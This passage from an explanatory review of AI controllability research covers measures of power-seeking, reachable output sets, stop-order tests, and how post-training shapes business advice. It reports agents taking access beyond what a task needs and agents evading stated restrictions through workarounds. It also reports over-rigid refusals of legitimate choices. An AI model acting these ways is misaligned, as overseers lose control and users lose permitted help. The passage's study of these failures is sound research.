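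Garg and colleagues also proposed estimating maximum empowerment from recordings by training a policy to make its possible futures as distinct as it can. Empowerment should have been high near the ball, where the robot could push it or walk away. But in one dataset, nearly all the recordings near the ball showed the robot pushing it. When the researchers kept the trained policy too close to the recordings, the estimate collapsed near the ball because the data contained too few examples of the robot walking away. Any measure based on past behaviour could fail in the same way, for example by missing an agent's unused access to a sensitive system.

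Other researchers have tried to measure agency itself. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, used empowerment to distinguish simulated agents with no, intermediate and high agency in a T-shaped maze. They argue that as agents get better at exploring to resolve uncertainty, external constraints will become less effective, and people will have to control agents by shaping their preferences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations, which could reveal differences that transcripts do not.

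Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, addressed the question of authorisation that EELMA leaves open. They put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and defined the minimum access that each task required. Language-model judges flagged any access beyond that minimum. For instance, an agent asked to configure remote login would exceed that minimum if it also added its own key to the administrator's account.

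After a correction based on human judgements, the estimated rate of power-seeking across 2,800 tasks ranged from zero to about 5 per cent, depending on the model. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time. Subtle cases are harder to judge because judges can disagree about what a task requires. The researchers had to revise the judges' instructions when the judges flagged too much.

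A company could combine the two methods, using EELMA to flag actions that seem to have expanded an agent's influence and a judge to decide whether the task called for them. The judge would still miss anything EELMA didn't flag, including access that the agent had gained but not yet used.

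## Which outputs a user can reach by prompting a chatbot

EELMA estimates how much a language model's actions change its surroundings. In an ordinary conversation, the user also influences the model, because its replies depend on the messages the user chooses to send. In 2023, researchers began applying to chatbots the terms that control engineers already used for systems steered from outside.

A starting context is all the text a model has received before the user tries to steer it, such as the developer's instructions and the opening lines of the chat. The reachable set from a context x₀ contains every output that some series of user messages can produce within t turns:

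R(x₀, t) = {y : some messages u₁, …, u_t lead from x₀ to output y}

The controllable set contains only the outputs that a user can reach from every starting context, so it is the intersection of all the reachable sets.

Suppose a hospital chatbot can explain a test result in plain English, in medical terms or in rhyme. After a greeting, a patient can get any of the three by asking. After the patient pastes in a long laboratory report, no request produces a rhyme. The reachable set has three members after the greeting and two after the report, and the controllable set has two, plain English and medical terms. If the model always gives the same reply to the same messages, the user's empowerment over the chatbot is the logarithm of the number of reachable outputs, just as the agent's empowerment in the maze was the logarithm of the number of reachable cells.

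### Unlikely outputs can still be within reach

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) responded to reports that users had led a popular chatbot to make statements that readers found disturbing. They treated all sentences with the same meaning as a single state and argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a very small probability, so a skilled adversary could in principle steer it anywhere. They added that designers can add safeguards that act before the conversation enters an undesirable region, much as a robot's safety filter acts before a crash becomes unavoidable.

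Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested a narrower version of the question, limited to the next token, on three open-weight models. Their main finding was that even improbable outputs can be reachable. Adding a short prompt before the text made some of the tokens that a model had ranked least likely the most likely.

However, when the researchers drew target tokens evenly from the whole ranking, their search failed for more than half of them in the model they report most fully. A failed search does not prove that an output is unreachable, so the successes give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Bhargava and colleagues also derived an upper limit for a single layer of the kind that passes information between tokens, showing that some outputs of such a layer are impossible for any prompt of a given length. *When control meets large language models*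 (2026) points out that this limit excludes fewer outputs as prompts get longer.

An output that is rare in ordinary use may still be easy to produce on purpose. A chatbot might reveal a confidential record at random in one conversation in a million, or it might reveal the record every time it receives a particular message, which users send in one conversation in a million. The record would appear equally often in the logs, but in the second case anyone who learned the message could get the record at will.

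### Estimating reachable sets from samples

Nobody can try every message. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, therefore stop asking which exact texts a user can reach and estimate the range of some measurable property. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a readout, which is a function that gives each output a score or a category. It might score how formal a text is, from 0 to 1, or count the objects in a picture.
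2. Divide the possible scores into bins. Bins 0.1 wide divide the formality scale into 10.
3. Pick a starting context and a distribution of user messages, such as requests for levels of formality spread evenly from 0 to 1.
4. Draw messages at random, run the conversation each time, and mark the bin where the output falls. The marked bins are the estimated reachable set.
5. Repeat from other randomly drawn contexts, and keep only the bins that were marked every time. These are the estimated controllable set.

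Random sampling will miss bins that it almost never hits, so the user of the method has to set a probability floor, p. The guarantee covers only bins that a random conversation hits with probability p or more. With N bins and an accepted chance δ of missing any of them, the number of samples must be at least N and at least

m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

With 10 bins and a floor of 5 per cent, the probability that m samples all miss a given bin is at most 0.95^m. The probability of missing at least one of the 10 bins is therefore at most 10 × 0.95^m, which first drops below 5 per cent at m = 104, so 104 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence. This calculation requires no assumptions about how the model works.

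Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They treated 10,000 of its replies as the ground truth and ran the procedure 200 times. About 40 samples would have been enough, so 104 was conservative in that case.

The number of contexts comes from a similar calculation. A single odd context could empty the strict intersection, so the theory aims at a more lenient set, the bins that at least a share 1 − α of contexts can reach. The required number of contexts is

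k = log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

where ε is the tolerated amount of wrongly included bins and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With α at 0.1 and both error terms at 0.05, k is 57. A bin that fewer than 90 per cent of contexts can reach has less than a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving 57 rounds.

These figures require 57 × 104 = 5,928 conversations, but the guaranteed confidence in the final answer is only 0.95 to the power 58, or about 5 per cent, because all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once. GenCtrl's software deals with this by using stricter error terms for the separate steps. By the same formulas, 61 contexts with 203 samples each would give 95 per cent confidence overall and would require 12,383 conversations.

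The method can also omit bins that belong in the lenient set, an error the theorem does not cover. A bin that 95 per cent of contexts can reach belongs in that set, but it has only about a 5 per cent chance of remaining after all 57 rounds. This contradicts Cheng and colleagues' statement that their estimate never omits such a bin. Because a few awkward contexts can produce a negative result, a finding that a model is controllable is stronger evidence than a finding that it is not.

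### Asking small models for a formal story

In the main experiment, the researchers asked three small open-weight models for stories at different levels of formality, and a neural network scored each story. If the score didn't match the requested level, the next message included the score and said whether the story was too formal or too informal. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting contexts.

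None of the three models was fully controllable after five turns of this feedback, and all leaned towards formal text. When the opening request also included five examples of texts with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality within five turns, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For the two successful models, a single turn with examples widened the controllable set more than five turns of feedback without them. For SmolLM3-3B, the five turns of feedback widened it more.

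A model can produce outputs across the range of formality and still miss the level a user requests. When asked for 25.65 per cent formality, Qwen3-4B first wrote a line about the weather that scored 12.27 per cent, and then one that scored 25.24. When asked for 96.31 per cent, it kept rewording the same stiff sentence, and its first four attempts all scored between 99.6 and 99.8. Measuring coverage with bins 10 percentage points wide hides this failure, because 96 and 99 per cent fall in the same bin.

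Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality scale rose with size. The match between requested and actual formality improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the largest model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that picked levels at random. Commercial chatbots are far larger than any of these models, so these failures may not carry over to them.

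Performance on one task was a poor guide to performance on another. When asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B could be steered over 61 per cent of the range and Qwen3-4B over only 7 per cent, partly because Qwen repeated stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Yet Qwen was perfectly controllable when asked for an odd or an even number, and Gemma was not. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still failed the test, because the test counts only the outputs that can be reached from every context, and a few contexts that block one of the answers are enough to exclude it.

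The image models were harder to steer. FLUX-s, the best of them, was typically off by about 3.5 when asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, although it drew more when asked for more. Models asked to put an object in a particular corner tended to put it in the centre.

The most instructive result was for colour saturation, where two image models produced every level from 0 to 100 per cent, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested. The models were controllable by the formal definition, because a reachable set includes any output that some message produces, whether or not the user could have guessed the message. The paper's main text describes saturation as uncontrollable, while its appendix calls these two models "theoretically controllable". Both descriptions make sense. If the same prompt always gives the same picture,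 a user who kept a record of which request produced which saturation could get any level, but one who simply asked for 30 per cent could not rely on getting it.

### Large for some requests and empty for others

For safety, the reachable set should be large for legitimate requests and empty for harmful ones. The hospital chatbot should be able to explain a discharge letter in plain English from any context, so that explanation should be in the intersection of the reachable sets. It should not reveal another patient's record in any context, so the record should be outside their union, which contains everything a user can reach from at least one context.

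GenCtrl reports the intersection of the reachable sets, which contains only the outputs a user can reach from every sampled context. If 40 per cent of contexts let a user extract a record, that outcome would almost certainly drop out of the controllable set during the 57 rounds. An inspector could instead take the union of the reachable sets, since the toolkit keeps every sampled conversation. But the sampling plan would also have to change, because if one context in a hundred allowed the disclosure, a sample of 57 contexts would include no such context 56 per cent of the time.

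The probability floor causes a similar problem within each context. Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins, safe and unsafe, when a detailed estimate is impractical. With a 5 per cent floor and 95 per cent confidence, two bins need 72 samples. An unsafe reply that appears in 1 per cent of conversations would be absent from all 72 samples nearly half the time.

Lowering the floor requires many more samples. One of the paper's examples tests whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score within a certain range. With 8 bins and a floor of 0.1 per cent, the formula requires 5,073 samples. (The paper gives 2,204, apparently because it mixes two kinds of logarithm.) With two bins and a floor of one in a million, the formula requires about 3.7 million samples for each context.

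These rare events matter because people use chatbots so heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear thousands of times daily.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each test query will produce the behaviour, even when it is tiny, instead of sampling until the behaviour appears. They then measure how fast the highest probabilities rise as the set of queries grows, and extend the trend to larger sets. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method needs less testing than repeated sampling to measure such rare behaviour, but it relies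 on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the queries in real use.

Attackers violate both that assumption and GenCtrl's. A bin's probability depends on which messages the inspector sampled. With plain requests and feedback, Gemma3-4B could not cover the whole formality scale, but it could when the request included examples. Messages outside the first distribution could therefore reach the missing outputs. An output that never appears in such a test is probably rare for people who write messages like those in the test, but the test provides much weaker evidence about someone deliberately looking for an exception.

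*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) is more confident, and proposes certificates based on reachable sets as a tool for regulators. It argues that a benchmark measures typical behaviour on a fixed test that developers can game, while a certificate comes with a stated confidence and holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". It illustrates this with Gemma's formality results when the prompt contains no examples. Almost half of the formality scale lies outside the controllable set, and the paper describes that part as certified unreachable.

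The GenCtrl paper, which Amo Alonso co-wrote, warns that its guarantees hold only for the chosen messages, readout and starting contexts. The theorem is distribution-free only in the sense that it works whatever distribution the inspector chooses. A certificate could still be useful to a regulator if it specified the messages it covered, as a fire rating specifies the temperature and the time.

Amo Alonso and Pavone improve one detail by keeping bins that sampling reached from at least a share 1 − α of the contexts, instead of from every one. This makes a few awkward contexts less likely to remove a bin that belongs in the set. However, the figure of 57 contexts depends on the strict intersection, so the looser rule would need a new calculation.

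### Whether a harmful set can be empty at all

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that several common network designs, including the type behind GPT models, are surjective for almost every setting of their parameters. This means that every possible output has some input that produces it. The result does not depend on how the network was trained, which gives a theoretical reason to doubt that safety training can ever make a harmful output unreachable.

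The proof assumes that inputs are lists of numbers that can vary continuously, but a chatbot's user can only send text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁷⁰ outputs of a hundred tokens. If a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, each prompt produces only one output, so ten-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of the hundred-token outputs.

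But this counting argument gives little protection. Nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, and an attacker needs only one of the many possible wordings of a harmful instruction. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that their theorem shows only that an input exists. Finding it might take more computation or information than anyone has. A developer can aim to make harmful outputs hard to reach, or put a separate check between the model and the user. Neither measure requires every harmful output to be unreachable.

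### Reaching "stop" from every context

In AI safety, "controllability" can also mean authority over a system. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define it as the ability of people in charge to halt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it runs. They argue that safety needs controllability as a goal separate from alignment, the training that makes a model follow human preferences and values. A model could behave well on average and still continue when someone tells it to stop.

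The two meanings are connected because "stopped" is an outcome that an authorised person should be able to reach from every context, however long the agent has been working and whatever other instructions it has received. In GenCtrl's terms, "stopped" should be in the controllable set with a horizon of one turn. How much flexibility a system offers ordinary users does not determine whether it meets this requirement.

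To test agents, Li and colleagues wrote 900 risky tasks, each with a restriction the agent should respect. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, kept pursuing the forbidden goal in 63 per cent of them. Adding publicly available safety skills reduced this rate to 58 per cent, and an automated system for selecting skills reduced it to 59 per cent. On tasks involving gathering information about internal systems, the rate stayed at 90 per cent or above in all three versions. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same goal.

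A high score could mean that the agent ignores people in authority, or only that it goes along with harmful requests. Li and colleagues drew many of the tasks from known ways of tricking models, and each task put the restriction and the dangerous goal in the same prompt. Sending a stop message halfway through harmless work would separate the two failures.

The agents tend to treat a restriction as one more piece of conversation. If an operator can stop an agent only by writing to it, anyone else who can get text in front of the agent may be able to override the order. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that every tool call has to pass through, so that the operator's control no longer depends on how the model interprets a message. This is like locking the theatre corridor instead of telling the robot to stay out, and like the lock, the layer works only on actions that have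 to pass through it.

### Reach by prompting and reach by retraining

All the reachable sets so far are for a model with fixed parameters. Someone who can retrain the model can also leave its parameters alone and use any prompt an ordinary user can, so their reachable set is at least as large as an ordinary user's and may be much larger. GenCtrl's definitions cover retraining, since an input can be any change a person can make, but its experiments used only prompts.

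Developers rely on training to put harmful behaviour out of reach, but Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that the resulting alignment is not robust to small changes in a model's parameters. A little more training, even for another purpose, may therefore bring back a behaviour that no tested prompt could produce. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model, while a commercial chatbot can be retrained only by its developer and any customers to whom the developer offers retraining as a service.

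Developers also need to be able to reach a wide range of outputs by retraining a model so that they can correct its faults, just as the hospital keeps its robot's maintenance port open. But each round of retraining can change which outputs users can reach by prompting, so the hospital would have to repeat its prompting tests on the chatbot after every update.

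## Language models before and after alignment training

A language model's initial training only teaches it to continue text. Before releasing it as a chatbot, the developer usually retrains it heavily, and this post-training makes it follow instructions and the developer's values. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements tested how far post-training narrows the advice that a company can get from a model. Park argues that a company buying a commercial model also takes on the developer's value judgements, a problem that "better prompting cannot resolve".

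### A budget for changing the answer

Suppose a hospital asks a model whether to repair an ageing lift now or wait. With neutral wording, the model might choose "repair" in 90 per cent of runs, which is its default. If the hospital adds that it is short of money, the proportions may change. Park measures the size of the change as a divergence between the two distributions:

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p ln(p/p₀)

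Here p₀ is the default distribution over the options and p is the distribution in the new context. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm scores each action with the same quantity, but Park uses natural logarithms, which give results in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The behavioural feasible set for a context x contains every distribution within a deviation budget κ(x):

F(x) = {p : D(p‖p₀) ≤ κ(x)}

In this model, a company can shift the answers within the set by changing its prompts and workflow, but only someone with access to the model's parameters can make the set larger.

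With two options, the smallest change that overturns a default is one that brings it down to an even split. If the model chooses its default with probability p₀, this requires a budget of at least

κ_rev = ½ ln(1/[4p₀(1 − p₀)])

The threshold is 0.51 nats for a 90 per cent default, 1.61 for 99 per cent and 2.76 for 99.9 per cent, so each additional nine adds a little over 1 nat. Nobody outside the developer can observe the budget, so Park estimates the threshold from the default, puts the model under pressure, and checks whether the answer changes.

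### Twenty business decisions

Park wrote 20 scenarios covering physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. Each offered a cautious option, in line with the values that developers say they train for, and an alternative that suited the business. In one, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing while monitoring the contamination or stop production until it found the source.

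Park tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B, the last both before post-training (Llama Base) and after (Llama Instruct). He left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many scenarios, so the results exclude the most restrictive behaviour he found. Each model answered every scenario with neutral wording and under three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding immediate cuts, a threat of bankruptcy within months, and competitors who had already chosen the less cautious option. It gave 50 one-letter answers to each version of each scenario, or 4,000 in all.

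He considered only scenarios where the cautious option made up at least half of the answers by default, and counted a reversal when pressure brought it below half.

| | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a cautious default | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reversals under pressure | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 5 of 57 (8.8%) | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

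Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, such as contractors and suppliers' workers, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11 per cent.

Llama Instruct reversed more often where the estimated threshold was low. Under pressure, it reversed two of its four defaults with thresholds below 0.3 nats and none of the nine with thresholds above 1 nat. Park suggests that a company could therefore use a model's default to predict whether the model will change its advice. The results for GPT-5 mini are evidence against this. The model chose the cautious option in all 50 neutral runs of every scenario, so its defaults looked identical, yet it reversed in eight scenarios and did not in the other twelve.

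### How far the answers moved

A reversal rate depends both on where a model starts and on how far it moves. To separate the two, the table gives the share of answers that chose the cautious option, averaged over all 20 scenarios in Park's published results.

| Context | Llama Base | Llama Instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.9% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Shareholder pressure | 37.3% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 100% |
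| Threat of bankruptcy | 32.1% | 67.5% | 63.7% | 95.0% |
| Competitors less cautious | 52.6% | 95.5% | 83.5% | 100% |

The threat of bankruptcy shifted Llama Base's answers by 17 percentage points and Llama Instruct's by 22. On Park's divergence measure, applied to these averages, the shift was about three times as large for Llama Instruct (0.17 nats, against 0.06 for Llama Base). Shareholder pressure shifted both models' answers by about 11 points. Post-training therefore changed Llama's defaults a great deal but did not make its answers less responsive to pressure, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that alignment makes a model "substantially less able to shift its recommendation". That description does fit Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its answers in only one of 60 cases.

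Mentioning competitors made both versions of Llama more cautious on average, so a third of the tests put little or no effective pressure on these models. Without those tests, Llama Instruct's reversal rate would have been 13 per cent.

Many of Llama Base's reversals also came in scenarios where its choices were split almost evenly to begin with. In one scenario, a company had to decide whether to reopen a promotion process that had produced a one-sided shortlist. Llama Base chose the cautious option in 52 per cent of neutral runs and in 28, 44 and 48 per cent under pressure, which counts as three reversals out of three. GPT-5 mini chose it in 100 per cent of neutral runs and in 40, 0 and 84 per cent under pressure, which counts as two.

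Mutual information ranks the two models in the opposite order. If the four contexts are equally likely, knowing the context reveals 0.03 bits about Llama Base's answer and 0.59 bits about GPT-5 mini's. Llama Base reaches at most about 0.12 bits in any scenario. Like the robot on the slippery floor, it could give either answer, but the company had little control over which.

### A settled answer or an inability

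The food-safety result does not seem to be a fault, because contaminated food is no safer when a company is close to bankruptcy. A good adviser would give the same answer either way. Money matters more directly when a company is deciding whether to turn long-term contractors into employees with benefits. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its answer only in that scenario, where the threat of bankruptcy changed it in all 50 runs.

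GPT-5 mini was more flexible, sometimes for poor reasons. In one scenario, a form could ask customers for extra data that was useful for analysis but not essential. The model kept the field optional in every run that involved shareholder pressure or a threat of bankruptcy, but made it compulsory in every run where it was told that competitors had already done so. Under Park's measure, this is a sign of a larger feasible set, though someone worried about manipulation would consider it a weakness.

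Other cases of rigidity look less sensible. Claude Haiku 4.5 never agreed to rely on industry averages for suppliers' emissions, even when the company was close to collapse. Many people would consider using averages a legitimate choice, and a company using the model as an adviser would have reason to want to know that the model was unlikely to recommend it.

The experiment cannot show whether a model that keeps its answer under pressure is unable to give another or has a settled preference. A pharmacist who refuses to dispense expired medicine, however hard her manager pushes, would change her mind if she learned that the date on the box was a misprint. Park tested the effect of pressure but not of new facts like this. A better test would be to tell the model that the contamination readings came from a faulty sensor and see whether it still advised stopping production. If it did, that would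 be much stronger evidence that it was unable to give another answer.

Park kept the prompts simple to reveal default behaviour and required one-letter answers. This was reasonable for measuring defaults, but it provides little support for the claim that no prompt could change them. In the formality experiments with small chatbots, adding a few examples to the request widened the range of outputs users could reach. Even 50 identical answers out of 50 are compatible with a model that gives the other answer up to 7 per cent of the time.

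His practical advice does not depend on that claim. He recommends that companies test a model's defaults in each domain before buying it and repeat the tests after every update, because the developer can change the defaults without involving the customer. He also gives an example of how rigidity could do harm. A hospital required by law to allocate scarce treatment on clinical criteria might use a model that cannot endorse those criteria because it was trained against discrimination.

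### Ranking stakeholders

In another study, Park asked Llama Base and Llama Instruct to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Each model ranked them 50 times per decision. One decision was how to reduce costs when shareholders asked for aggressive cuts and employees asked the company to avoid layoffs.

Llama Base put shareholders first in 69 per cent of its rankings and customers first in 8 per cent. After post-training, shareholders came first in 28 per cent and customers in 42 per cent. Neither version was neutral, so a company that switched from one to the other would get a different set of priorities, probably without noticing.

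To measure the imbalance, Park gave each stakeholder points by rank, from 5 for first place to 1 for last, and converted the points into shares that add up to 1. Park then averaged each stakeholder's share over the runs and added up how far the averages were from an equal share of 0.2. The total was 0.316 for Llama Base and 0.300 for Llama Instruct. The highest possible total is 0.40, for a model that gives the same ranking every time. A model that ranks the five stakeholders at random scores zero on average and so counts as perfectly balanced, even though its rankings would be useless as advice to a company.

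Park concludes that balanced consideration is "not nearby" when the default is this uneven. But his formula puts the minimum budget for reaching balance at half the square of the imbalance, which is 0.05 nats for Llama Base. That is a tenth of the budget needed to overturn a 90 per cent default, though reaching balance could take more than the minimum. The study also used only neutral wording, so it shows that post-training moved the default priorities but not whether a user could move them again.

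### One budget or several

Park claims that flexibility and safety depend on the same deviation budget, so a developer who tightens it to prevent harmful advice also rules out some legitimate advice. The claim follows from his definition, because the divergence does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

Suppose a hospital asks a model how to free some beds. By default, the model recommends postponing planned operations in 60 per cent of runs, opening an extra ward in 39 per cent, and discharging patients who are not ready in 1 per cent. Raising the ward option to half of the answers takes a budget of about 0.025 nats. But with the same budget, a different context could raise unsafe discharges from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the budget is the only constraint, allowing the first change also allows the second.

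A developer can avoid this trade-off by excluding the unsafe option and leaving a generous budget for the rest. The trade-off returns when an option is harmful in some cases and right in others. For example, early discharge may suit a patient who has a nurse at home, so banning it would sometimes prevent good advice. The model has to distinguish these cases.

The definition also allows the budget to vary with the context, and the results suggest that it does. In the promotion scenario, the threat of bankruptcy took GPT-5 mini from always choosing the cautious option to never choosing it, a change of more than 2 nats even after allowing for sampling error. In the scenario about a manufacturing defect, the same threat changed nothing. The model may have had different budgets for the two subjects, or its default in the second may have been too close to certain for 50 runs to measure.

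The alignment tax is a related idea. It refers to the capability that a model loses when its developer makes it safer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, treats a model's internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Training can move the point by a distance of up to B. Moving it in one direction improves safety, and moving it in another improves some capability. If α is the angle between those directions, the greatest possible gain in safety for a given change in capability is

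ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

When the directions are at right angles, training can use all of B to improve safety and leave the capability unchanged. At 120 degrees, training can still achieve 87 per cent of that safety gain without reducing capability. At 180 degrees, every gain in safety reduces capability by an equal amount.

At an angle of zero, the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although Young describes this as the case where the trade-off is unavoidable. The confusion arises because the paper defines the tax rate as cos² α, which is 1 both when the directions agree and when they conflict. The geometry still shows that a limited amount of retraining does not by itself force a trade-off between safety and capability, since the trade-off depends on the angle.

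Part of the tax may also shrink as models grow. Young attributes this part to crowding, in which unrelated features overlap because a model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. Under the paper's assumptions, it roughly equals the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions, or 1 per cent for 40 capabilities in 4,000 dimensions. Overlap that comes from the data would remain in a model of any size.

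Young cites a training method that keeps safety changes orthogonal to other capabilities. The method lowered scores by less than 1 per cent on most benchmarks, and by up to 2.67 per cent on mathematics and coding. These results fit the theory, but Young does not claim them as evidence for it, because other theories would also fit them.

This budget limits what a developer can change by training, while Park's limits what a user can change by prompting. A model could keep all its capabilities after safety training and still give much narrower advice.

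### Measuring variety

Output diversity is how much a model's answers vary when it receives the same request many times. Researchers can measure it by sorting the answers by main idea and computing the entropy of the categories. If a chatbot compares time to a river in half its answers and to a thief in the other half, the entropy is 1 bit and the effective number of ideas is 2.

Sorting thousands of answers is laborious, so many studies use embeddings and calculate the cosine similarity between answers, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of answers. Suppose half the answers are about a river and half are about a thief. If a river answer and a thief answer have a similarity of 0.7, and answers with the same idea have a similarity of 1, Rao's entropy is 0.5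 × 0.3 = 0.15. If the two ideas had a similarity of only 0.1, it would be 0.45, although the effective number of ideas would still be 2. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread out in.

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for slogans or stories. They took 100 of these and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same sentence.

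For comparison with those figures, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs mostly answer different requests, so even a very inventive writer answering one request repeatedly would score higher.

They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Depending on how they identified the ideas, 20 or 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so a high score alone does not show that two answers share an idea. Some convergence remains, because 61 per cent of all pairs answering the same request exceeded that level in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes the random pairs as a reference for the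 scale, not a matched baseline.

The best-known example in the original paper was a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found that 80.5 per cent of 750 answers mentioned a river, while many other comparisons appeared less often. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, largely because some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.9. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the two clusters but accept that the answers are concentrated.

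It is unclear whether people would do better. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers through a crowdsourcing service but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Where the narrowing comes from

Neither of these studies compared the same models before and after post-training. Park's data allow this comparison for Llama, but only for choices between two options. With neutral wording, the average entropy of Llama's answers was 0.96 bits before post-training and 0.35 bits after. The measured entropy was zero for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

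A standard formula, which Park derives in an appendix, helps explain why training on human preferences can narrow a model's answers. If training maximises a reward U but also penalises moving away from a reference model, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(βU(y))

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Take the model before preference training as the reference, and suppose it is equally likely to give either of two good metaphors. If raters slightly prefer one and β is large enough to make βU differ by 3, the trained model will favour that one by about 20 to 1. The entropy then falls from 1 bit to 0.28, although both metaphors are good.

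Reasoning models often learn by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers, where every correct solution can earn the same reward. In that case, the formula leaves the relative odds of the correct solutions unchanged, so training should remove only the wrong ones. In practice, though, training can reinforce only the solutions the model tries, so a method it tries more often gets more reinforcement and may displace others that work equally well. A severe loss of variety of this kind is called entropy collapse.

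The scores used in training can also favour one taste over another. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers in a set, and the judges often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Language models and reward models, which score answers during training, matched human ratings less closely where people's preferences differed. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to make models reflect such differences instead of a single idea of quality. As part of the remedy, *Artificial Hivemind* recommends changes to training so that users get more varied answers without asking for them, but it did not test any such change.

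Schaeffer and colleagues show that prompting can also help. They asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the effective rank of the combined answers rose from 44 to 120. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and a larger share of the answers could not be classified. The prompt clearly made the text more varied, but it may not have produced more ideas.

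### Whether variety matters for safety

Jiang and colleagues call homogeneity a long-term AI safety risk because people who repeatedly read similar answers may come to think alike. They did not test whether this happens, or whether models with less varied answers behave more or less dangerously.

Based on their finding about different models, they warn that combining several models may not provide real diversity if the models had similar training. Suppose two models check an agent's actions and each misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. Together they would miss 1 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but 10 per cent if they always made the same mistakes, in which case the second checker would add nothing. In the experiment on text adventure games, all five overseers used the same underlying model, which makes shared mistakes more likely. But similar slogans are only weak evidence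 of similar mistakes, so a developer would have to measure the errors directly.

As with the robot at the junction, entropy gives little weight to rare harmful behaviour. Removing a dangerous answer that a chatbot gives one time in 1,000 might lower its entropy by 0.01 bits, while removing half its metaphors about time could lower it by one bit.

### What three developers chose in 2026

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot's release post describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 trained further with reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training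 text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, while trying to preserve general programming skills.

In Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. Its failure rate was twice as high, but it still did better than its predecessor.

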